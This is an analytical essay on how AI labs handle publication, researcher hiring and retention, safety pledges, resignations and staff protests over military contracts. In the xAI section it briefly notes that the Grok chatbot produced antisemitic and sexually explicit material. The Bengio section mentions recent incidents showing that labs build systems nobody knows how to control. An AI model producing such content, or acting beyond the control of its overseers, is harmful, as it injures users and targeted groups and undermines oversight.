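Labs also publish mathematics. AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* cites the mathematician Gil Kalai as saying that OpenAI released papers on 24 November 2026 that settled several open problems. Hammersley's *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (2026) describes a tweet in which an Anthropic employee announced that he had used the company's model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Such results advertise what a model can do but reveal almost nothing to competitors about how to train one. So labs seem to be sharing work that does not help rivals, including safety research.

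Labs do not share all safety findings freely either. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish, because they worry about trade secrets. If a company can remove findings it dislikes, the published safety papers will make its models look safer than they are.

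### Companies' influence on universities

Academic researchers brought the habit of publishing into companies, while companies have gained influence over academic research. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

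The 38% includes much work that academics led, because a paper by a Berkeley professor, her four students and a fifth student interning at Google counts as having a company author. The figure for models is stronger evidence of industry's lead, since it reflects computing power that universities cannot afford. According to MIT Sloan, US government agencies other than the Defense Department gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021, about what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

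Some researchers think this has narrowed the field. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies that found company research, and joint research with universities, concentrated on a few tasks and methods. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* also found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. The finding on influence is hard to reconcile with companies' high citation counts. Those counts may be high partly because companies hire people who were already successful, a possibility that *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) raises but cannot confirm or rule out.

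Money could also influence academics who stay at universities. Abdalla and Abdalla traced technology companies' payments to AI professors and compared those payments with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. One reply is that a company may pay for research without controlling its conclusions. Gebru worked at Microsoft when her study of face analysis with Buolamwini found fault with Microsoft's software. Her later dispute with Google shows that a company can stop tolerating criticism, although she was a Google employee, not a grant recipient. Another reply is that many academics could not study large models at all without company money.

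A professor hoping for a job at a lab has another reason to be tactful. In June 2026 Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, worried that companies were hiring the outside experts best placed to criticise them, and compared this with regulators who go to work for the industry they police. Academics who already depend on companies for computing power and hope to work for one may be less inclined to insist on openness when they get an offer.

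### Why scarce researchers could not keep labs open

Researchers' pay suggests that companies tightened their publication rules because secrecy became more valuable, rather than because they needed researchers less. DeepMind and Meta tightened their rules in 2025, when labs competed hardest for staff, and a company that could easily replace its researchers would not have offered them millions of dollars.

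Suppose that a lab has 1,000 researchers who would each give up $100,000 a year for the freedom to publish, saving the lab $100 million a year in pay. Suppose also that publishing its methods costs the lab 1% of its revenue, because rivals catch up sooner. A News puts Anthropic's revenue at $1 billion in late 2024 and $30 billion in April 2026. At the 2024 level, publishing costs $10 million and the lab should allow it. By 2026 the cost is $300 million and the lab should forbid it, though its researchers want to publish just as much as before. The $100,000 and the 1% are invented, but revenue grew so much that many other values would also switch the lab from allowing publication to forbidding it.

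Labs probably also had less need to offer openness to attract recruits. LeCun's case suggests that the researchers who most wanted to publish were often not the ones labs most wanted to hire. Many others would accept money or computing power instead, and Sauermann and Roach found that some would give up publishing without getting anything in return. Once OpenAI, Google and Meta had all become more secretive, researchers who objected had fewer other employers with enough chips for frontier work.

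DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers suggests that some of the pressure to publish remains. If its managers had cared only about secrecy, they could have banned these papers altogether. The delay still lets researchers claim credit for their work, and it gives DeepMind time to use their methods before competitors can read about them.

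## Hiring, pay and resignations as tests of a safety reputation

Researchers could not keep the labs open, but they can still choose which lab to work for. Anthropic talks more about safety than its main rivals and has been better at hiring and keeping researchers. If its safety reputation is the reason, other labs have to match that reputation or pay more. But in the same years Anthropic's shares rose enormously and programmers came to like its models, and either could have attracted the same people.

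### Who stays and who moves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to track how long people stay at AI labs and where they go next. It found that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

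That August, SignalFire also compared how many engineers each company hired with how many it lost, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Zeki Data later made a similar count of researchers and advanced engineers, and Nolan reported its figures.

| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per leaver (SignalFire, August 2025) | Researchers and engineers hired per leaver (Zeki) |
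|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic's 80% retention rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was very small then, and if 150 people joined in that period, chance alone could move the figure by six or seven points either way. We therefore can't say that Anthropic keeps people better than DeepMind does, but its 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably not due to chance alone. The start-ups' small staffs and short histories also make their retention hard to assess, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

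Early employees of a start-up are also unusual, because many know the founders and most hold shares that they would partly lose by leaving. Meta's 64% has a different problem, because it includes salespeople and people Meta laid off in 2022 and 2023. LinkedIn profiles don't usually show whether someone quit or lost the job.

The eight-to-one ratio depends partly on the sizes of the two labs. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, three would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. SignalFire says some of the flow is natural, since Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had many long-serving staff who were ready for a change. Moves between labs are also a small part of hiring. OpenAI is not on The Pragmatic Engineer's list of the companies that Anthropic hires from most. Google and Meta come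 first, as they do for OpenAI, so two labs with rather different reputations for safety hire mostly from the same large employers.

In its next report, SignalFire (2026) gave no new retention figures for individual labs, so Zeki's are the best update. They look spectacular for Anthropic, but a company that is growing fast will always hire many people for each one who leaves. Its hires have to replace the leavers and also supply the growth, so

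hires per leaver = 1 + (growth rate ÷ share of staff who leave).

Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If both lost 10% of their staff a year, Anthropic would hire about 16 people per leaver and OpenAI about 11. The actual ratios of 22 and 5.7 hires per leaver imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022. Still, faster growth explains only part of Anthropic's higher ratio, and its staff do seem to leave less often.

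### Amodei's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei wants companies to compete to build safer systems. He calls this a "race to the top" (Fortune, 2025) and contrasts it with a race to release products without minding the risks. Recruiting is supposed to be one way to encourage this competition. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that Amodei asks new employees to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. After this has happened five times, he says, the other company "gets really sick of it".

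The rival then starts a similar team or policy to avoid losing the next recruit. Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find something else to be first at, but more of the industry is now doing the safety work. On this theory, it makes sense to ask candidates to tell the rival why they declined, since its managers might otherwise assume they wanted more money. However, people turning down a job have a reason to sound principled, so they may cite safety more often than it was the deciding reason.

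Amodei gave his main example at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025. Anthropic was the first lab to publish a safety framework, which it calls a responsible scaling policy, and he said the other companies all followed within a few months. The dates fit this only in part:

- September 2023: Anthropic published its policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such documents by the next summit.
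- February 2025: Meta published a framework and xAI a draft, at about the time of that next summit.

OpenAI and perhaps DeepMind may have copied Anthropic's safety framework. Meta and xAI took 17 months to produce theirs, and had made a promise to governments in the meantime. Even OpenAI's timing is ambiguous, because the British government had asked leading labs for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* objects that similar frameworks may have developed in parallel at large labs facing similar regulatory pressure.

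Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may be another practice that one company copied from another. Anthropic is well known for this research and publishes it openly, and OpenAI and DeepMind have worked on it too. But Chris Olah led such research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so it is hard to tell who copied whom.

Rivals have been much slower to copy anything expensive. Amodei told the same audience that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but chose to wait, at a real commercial cost. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Google hurried out its own chatbot. A framework with few firm promises requires little from a lab beyond some staff time. If recruits are worth a few million dollars a year to a lab, we would expect it to copy documents and research teams but not delays, which is roughly what happened.

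Dubach thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. But they could also have more reason to copy it, since a bigger Anthropic takes more of their recruits.

### Interviews about values and money

Anthropic uses interviews to screen applicants for their values as well as their technical skills. By August 2026 it was also asking candidates a blunt question about money, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

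When a job is so valuable, an interview is a weak way to screen out people who mainly want money, because a candidate who wants the company's shares has every reason to say he doesn't care about them. In 2015, OpenAI's founders could deter such people by paying less than Google. Anthropic can't, because it pays some technical staff a base salary of up to $1.38 million, according to visa filings cited in Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic cree que los nuevos empleados llegarían a Claude* (2026), and they also get shares.

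The filter also works less well when fewer applicants believe in the mission. Suppose that 50 of every 100 qualified applicants believe in it and 50 want the money. If the interviewers pass 90% of the believers and wrongly pass 40% of the others, they hire 45 believers and 20 others, so 69% of new staff believe in the mission. If the company then becomes famous for making people rich and only 20 of every 100 applicants are believers, the same pass rates produce 18 believers and 32 others, and the share of believers among new staff falls to 36%.

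Anthropic has tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, so about two thirds of its staff are new. In February, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that everyone at Anthropic trusted that everyone else was there "for the right reason", but by August he was reportedly worried that some recruits were not.

### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta offered enormous pay to researchers at several labs in the same few months, which was close to an experiment on whether researchers care about safety. If they do, those at the most careful labs should have refused most often.

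Hayden Field (2025) reported in *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* that as many as ten top OpenAI researchers had joined Meta by July, along with at least two people from Anthropic and two from DeepMind. Some packages reportedly reached $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the offers because that would have been unfair to equally good colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta was trying to buy agreement with the mission, which could not be bought.

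The numbers are too small to prove him right. If OpenAI had three times Anthropic's staff, ten departures from OpenAI would be proportional to three or four from Anthropic, which lost at least two. We would also need to know how many people at each lab received an offer. The two Anthropic employees Mint names, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, were both returning to Meta, where they had worked before.

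Recruits also had reasons other than safety to refuse. One engineer told Field that he ignored Meta's recruiters because he had heard that people there worked around the clock, and he suspected that much of the pay depended on managers' subjective ratings. Meta's models were also weak at the time, and its best entry on one public leaderboard was in thirtieth place. A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for the refusals, though, because Zuckerberg implied that he could offer more per researcher than anyone else.

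Shares probably mattered more. Anthropic was worth $170 billion in August 2025, and a year later was negotiating at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). Ignoring dilution, someone with $20 million of shares who stayed would have had almost $118 million after a year. An employee who turned down $100 million from Meta may have lost nothing. He couldn't have known this in advance, but he could see that his company was growing fast, and may have been right to consider his shares the better bet.

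OpenAI's shares had also risen, from $67 in May 2023 to $210 at the end of 2024, yet it lost more people. A source told Field that OpenAI's staff had become less attached to the company after the board fired and rehired Altman, colleagues left for Anthropic, and OpenAI began changing its legal structure. That complaint is about trust and stability. Some of the disputes were also about safety, but a researcher with no fear of AI might still want to leave a company in turmoil.

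Safe Superintelligence contradicts the mission theory more directly. Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 to build safe, highly capable AI without selling anything first, so its staff should have been among the hardest to recruit with money. Meta tried to buy the company and failed. Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent* reports that co-founder Daniel Gross then joined Meta in June 2025. Andrew Tulloch, who had hesitated over OpenAI's low pay in 2016, left another start-up for Meta that October.

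DeepMind's early resistance did not last either. Over the year to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, which is known for caution, and nearly as many (21%) went to Meta, which is known for high pay.

Some researchers are now so rich that pay hardly affects where they work. An industry source told Field that at least a few hundred could afford to retire and would work only for leaders whose vision they shared. This is probably true, but that vision need not involve safety. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon told Mint that mission and culture matter more when the offers are not hugely different, and that preferences are "cyclic" because people want to work on whichever model is best at the time. Claude has been popular with programmers for as long as Anthropic has recruited so well, so we can't tell whether the model's popularity or the company's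 reputation for safety attracts people until the company has one without the other.

### xAI

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, several of them from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, but his pitch to recruits was mainly about understanding the universe and catching up with OpenAI. Safety policies came late, and the company's chatbot, Grok, later produced antisemitic and sexually explicit material. xAI still assembled a strong team and trained competitive models, because computing power, shares and the chance to work with Musk were enough to attract researchers.

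Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, around the time SpaceX took over the company. The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent* presents ideology and mission as stronger motives than pay for researchers who change labs, and gives departures from xAI as an example. But founders often leave after a takeover, and long hours, Musk's management and the wish to start something new could also explain the departures. One founder, Igor Babuschkin, did leave in 2025 to invest in AI safety research, among other things.

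Sorting would explain xAI's success in hiring even if researchers in general care about safety. A lab needs only a few hundred researchers, and can fill those places with people who don't mind a weak safety reputation.

### Jan Leike and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 is unusually informative because he did the same kind of work at both companies. At OpenAI, he and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured when it made the promise. Leike resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team.

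Leike seems to have judged OpenAI by its conduct, since the company's promises to his team had been generous. He also had somewhere to go. Anthropic had set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can replace some of its directors, which is closer to a costly commitment than a promise of computing power that nobody outside can check. (Lazzaro notes that it wasn't clear how this would work in practice.)

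OpenAI created a safety committee on its board that month. Leike's departure could have prompted this, but so could the outcry at the time over agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company, or a former director's claim that Altman had misled the board about safety.

Researchers who change companies to work on safety do not always stay long. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Six months later he moved to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

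### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week. Their reasons, which Scripps News describes, were quite different.

Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told it about their health, relationships and careers, and that a company selling advertising based on these conversations would be tempted to steer its users in ways nobody understands. She feared that OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistake of trying to keep people engaged above all else. Her objections are closer to the concerns of the AI ethics community and have little to do with losing control of AI.

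Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to ensure an organisation's values really governed its actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise, and he did not leave for a more careful lab. The BBC reported that he planned to study poetry. For someone who already works at the lab with the best reputation for safety, leaving the industry may be the only way to object.

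Public resignations make principle look like a more common reason for leaving than it is, because someone who quits over safety may write an essay about it, while someone who quits for higher pay rarely does. Two resignation letters in a week are therefore poor evidence of why researchers in general leave, though they are good evidence of what the two people who wrote them thought.

### After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

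Anthropic had promised in its scaling policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's abilities. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Less than a year earlier, Amodei had said that Anthropic had a good history of sticking to its commitments and that they had "held up pretty well", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post.

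Anthropic, a lab known for caution, had withdrawn its most demanding promise, which should have been a good test of whether researchers choose it for its promises. Sharma resigned too early to be responding to the announcement, though he may have known what was coming. Jacob Coxon resigned more than six months after the announcement. Comparing Anthropic's departures in spring 2026 with those from other labs would tell us more than either resignation, but Zeki's ratio for Anthropic covers 2025.

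Anthropic continued to recruit and was growing very fast. It was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in a twelve-month period that included about six months after the change. Most recruits either did not care much about the pledge or cared but had no better alternative. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. A researcher who left Anthropic over the pause pledge would have struggled to find a frontier lab with a stronger one.

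The episode is also evidence against the idea of a race to the top. If rivals had copied the promise to pause, Anthropic would not have needed to worry about them getting ahead. Anthropic's caution now explicitly depends on how far ahead it is, as OpenAI's had depended on what its rivals released.

### What Anthropic's share offering changes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the offering made hundreds of its employees millionaires, according to Fore. In August 2026, $100,000 of shares received in 2023 were already worth about $23 million on paper, before dilution.

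Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. Once the company goes public, they can sell on the market, generally after a waiting period of some months. A researcher might own $23 million of shares and be due another $2 million over the next two years if she stays. Before the offering, nearly all her wealth is in a company that can decide when she sells. Once she can sell the $23 million, resigning costs her only the $2 million and her salary, so her threat to leave is much more believable.

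While she still holds the shares, though, she loses money when the company is careful. Postponing a model would cost her more than $1 million if it reduced the share price by 5%. Employees who never sell may therefore become more sympathetic to fast releases. One way to avoid this is to pledge to donate the equity, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports Coxon has done.

The employees who joined first have the most shares to sell, and they joined when Anthropic was small and its mission was a larger part of what it could offer. If they are also the most worried about AI, the offering has given the most financial independence to the people most likely to use it. New recruits join at a very high valuation and can't expect their shares to rise 230-fold again. Anthropic will have to attract them with ordinary pay, interesting work or its values, and it may learn how much its values matter to recruits.

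### Whether worried researchers should stay

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, published an open letter to lab employees in October 2026 under the title *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) argues in roughly four steps:

1. Companies are building systems that nobody knows how to control, and recent incidents have shown this.
2. Their safety work does not slow the race enough, and sometimes has to serve the aim of making the next model easier to ship.
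3. Governments are unlikely to regulate in time.
4. Researchers who leave can help to build AI that is safe by design, and he thinks they are more likely to succeed outside.

He also says that he ignored colleagues' warnings for years because he loved his work and needed to believe it was harmless, and he suggests that lab employees may be doing the same. He quotes Coxon on colleagues who are resigned to the race and just try to make their own work as safe as possible.

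Bengio stands to gain if researchers follow his advice, because he runs LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that needs staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. But LawZero also makes his advice more practical, because it offers people a way to continue in the field. For most researchers, the safety-minded employers outside the frontier labs used to be universities with few chips.

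He concedes that there are reasons to stay, mainly that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Effective altruists' argument for joining labs, that a replacement might care less about safety, also applies to staying. The value of staying then depends on how the researcher differs from that replacement. An employee who finds a dangerous flaw before release may prevent more harm than a critic who reads about it afterwards.

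The replacement argument gives safety staff more reason to stay than it gives researchers who make models more capable. A lab will struggle to replace a scarce capabilities researcher, so his departure will slow it down. If an equally scarce safety researcher leaves, there may be a gap in the safeguards. Bengio tries to answer this with his second step, since safety research that mainly helps a lab release its next model faster does not slow the race either.

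The debate also affects people who haven't yet joined a lab. In an essay for Lawfare, Frazier and Bharat Chandar, who work at the University of Texas and Stanford, say they turned down lab work because society needs people outside the companies who know enough to govern them. They note that the median OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of human work each day, using models months ahead of anything the public has, and they see this as a dangerous concentration of expertise. An academic who wants to understand the technology could see the same facts as a reason to accept the job.

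Neither side can easily show that it is right. When an employee persuades a lab not to release something, outsiders may never hear of it, and the staff who stay have a reason to overestimate how often this happens. When someone resigns, we don't know what they would have achieved by staying.

### When the most worried people leave

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them are worried enough to want to slow down. In one year, a quarter of those 200 leave, along with 5% of the others, which leaves 150 worried researchers out of 910. If the lab then grows to 3,000 researchers and one in ten recruits is worried, it will have 359 worried researchers, or 12% of the staff instead of 20%. A manager who polled the staff before and after would find much less worry, even though nobody had changed their mind.

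In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the loss of a group's doubters to "evaporative cooling". A liquid cools when its hottest molecules escape, and in the same way, the remaining members of a group are more convinced after those with the most doubts leave. Each departure then makes the next more likely, because someone who is slightly worried has fewer allies in meetings and may begin to feel alone in their concern.

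When a lab loses the researchers most worried about safety, it becomes easier to run without them, because fewer of the people it still needs will threaten to leave when it next breaks a promise. This may have happened to OpenAI twice. It lost Anthropic's founders by 2021 and much of its safety staff in 2024. Each time, a rival gained people who might have argued for caution inside OpenAI, though they might have been ignored.

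## Staff protests over military work

Researchers who object to their employer's conduct can also stay and try to change it. In 2018, protests by thousands of employees led Google to give up a Pentagon contract and renounce AI weapons. In 2026, Google signed a much broader contract despite objections from many of its AI researchers, even though such researchers had become far more expensive to replace.

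### Project Maven

The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that finds and classifies objects in drone footage. That September, Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for it. Fortune (2018) described the deal as part of an effort by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to sell computing services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Google called the work "non-offensive", but the software could help the military choose targets for drone strikes.

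*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that by early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest to Sundar Pichai. They asked Google to cancel the Pentagon contract and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018). They also warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to compete for talent. Signatures later passed 4,000, about 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, and at least a dozen employees resigned.

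Academics also wrote to Google asking it to withdraw, according to Business Insider. Many of the Google researchers who objected had come from universities, and some were still professors, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (pbokelly, 2018). Geoffrey Hinton, who helped run Google's Toronto laboratory, had left the United States in the late 1980s partly because he was reluctant to take Defense Department money. Jeff Dean had signed a letter against autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders had sold their company to Google under an agreement that ruled out military use of its technology.

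In April, Greene told staff she was sorry Google had signed the contract without ethical principles in place, and said it would write some before taking on similar work, according to Fortune (2018). On 1 June she announced that Google would not renew the contract. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). A week later Google published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

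Google left Maven when the contract ended in March 2019. But it had never promised to avoid all military work, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts. Maven continued without Google, and the military has reportedly used it for targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

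Microsoft's employees had less success that year when they asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Its president, Brad Smith, answered that Microsoft should support the people who defend the country, and that working with them would let it join the debate about responsible use of the technology. Microsoft kept its bid in and won the contract in October 2019 (Aiken, Kagan and Page, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, 2020).

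### The end of Google's weapons pledge

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, TechRadar reports. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis said the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. He said that several companies' frontier models were now widely available and that American technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026).

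The change had consequences a year later. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. When staff heard that Google was negotiating on these terms, hundreds of its AI researchers signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 600 employees signed at first and about 1,000 in the end. An organiser told The Irish Times that there was "almost total consensus" in DeepMind against the programme. But organisers have a reason to claim wide support, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff did not know about the deal.

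Google signed anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. The agreement states that Google's models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits, and that Google must remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses. Google cannot veto how the government uses the models, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

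DeepMind's British staff then tried to form a union. In a vote of DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union, 98% wanted it to represent them. They asked for

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the 2018 pledge
- an independent ethics body
- a personal right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Some staff also considered "research strikes", avoiding work likely to improve Google's main products. According to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership*, Google said there had been no vote to unionise at that stage. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that, after months of unproductive meetings, two unions applied on 12 November 2026 to the government body that can order a ballot. About 1,000 people would be eligible to vote. If the unions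 win, British law would require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its military contracts.

Others have resigned, including Sofia Liguori, who had worked at DeepMind on routing electricity more efficiently. She left in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Liguori's campaign helped to make Google back down over gagging former staff, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, but Google has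 not changed the Pentagon contract.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic is the one leading lab that refused the Pentagon's terms, but it has accepted military work. It says it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, in June 2024. A year later, it and three other companies each signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes two uses of Claude models that Anthropic asked to exclude during contract talks in early 2026. The first was fully autonomous weapons, because Anthropic thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. The second was mass surveillance of Americans, which it called a violation of fundamental rights. Only the surveillance objection is a matter of principle, since Anthropic could drop its objection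 to weapons once it judged its models reliable enough.

The dispute moved quickly, as the court record summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) shows:

- 24 February: Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses".
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 27 February: President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries.
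- 6 March: The Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The removal was awkward because Claude was built into the Maven Smart System, the military's platform for organising intelligence. El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude* reports that analysts kept using it in operations against Iran. Anthropic's exceptions therefore allowed much work that Google's 2018 protesters would have rejected.

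Amodei seems to have refused without a revolt among his staff, so the refusal is weak evidence of recruitment pressure and better evidence of which commitments the company was willing to lose money to keep. The contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue by that spring, although the blacklisting also put business with defence contractors at risk. On the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Employees may have valued both commitments, but a pause could have lost the company its place among the leading labs.

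Staff opinion may have mattered more afterwards. Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, but does not say how. If so, the staff had some influence because Anthropic had recruited people who admired its limits.

As of 20 November 2026, the dispute was still unresolved. The government had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Defense Department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive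 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's agreement and its staff

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, but soon after the ban it signed its own agreement allowing "all lawful use". Its researchers objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

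OpenAI's staff may have got slightly more than Google's. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, a guarantee missing from Google's. But OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and other clauses may weaken the guarantee. Altman also told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about how the military uses its technology, according to TechRadar. We can't separate the effect of the staff's objections from that of the boycott because the two came at the same time.

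Employees also tried to act together across companies. Curi reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed public letters at important moments in their companies' dealings with the government, and that many did so again in July over the pace of AI. Acting together makes sense because each lab fears losing work to its competitors. But by May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted the Pentagon's language.

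### What AI professionals say they would work on

Despite the protests, most of the people with AI skills who answered a 2020 survey were open to working on projects funded by the Defense Department. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 such people at American companies that spring, and 160 replied. About 38% of them felt positive about the work, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

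Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment, describing one of five imaginary contracts to each respondent and asking whether they would work on it if their employer won it.

| Contract | Respondents | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Predicting extreme weather for disaster relief with allies | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle | 19 | 42% |

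The 42% is only eight people. The gap between responses to American disaster relief and to the American battlefield is too large to be chance, but because the groups are so small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 17 to 71 percentage points. An autonomous weapon would probably have put off more people than the headset did, as it put off most conference authors in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

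Few of CSET's respondents would have made much trouble for their employer over a battlefield contract. They most often said they would avoid working on it themselves, and were least likely to say they would resign, protest in public or speak out by name. A company can easily accommodate people who just want a different project, at least while it has enough other staff. Accommodating them is harder with a general-purpose model such as Gemini, because everyone who improves the model also improves the version the military uses.

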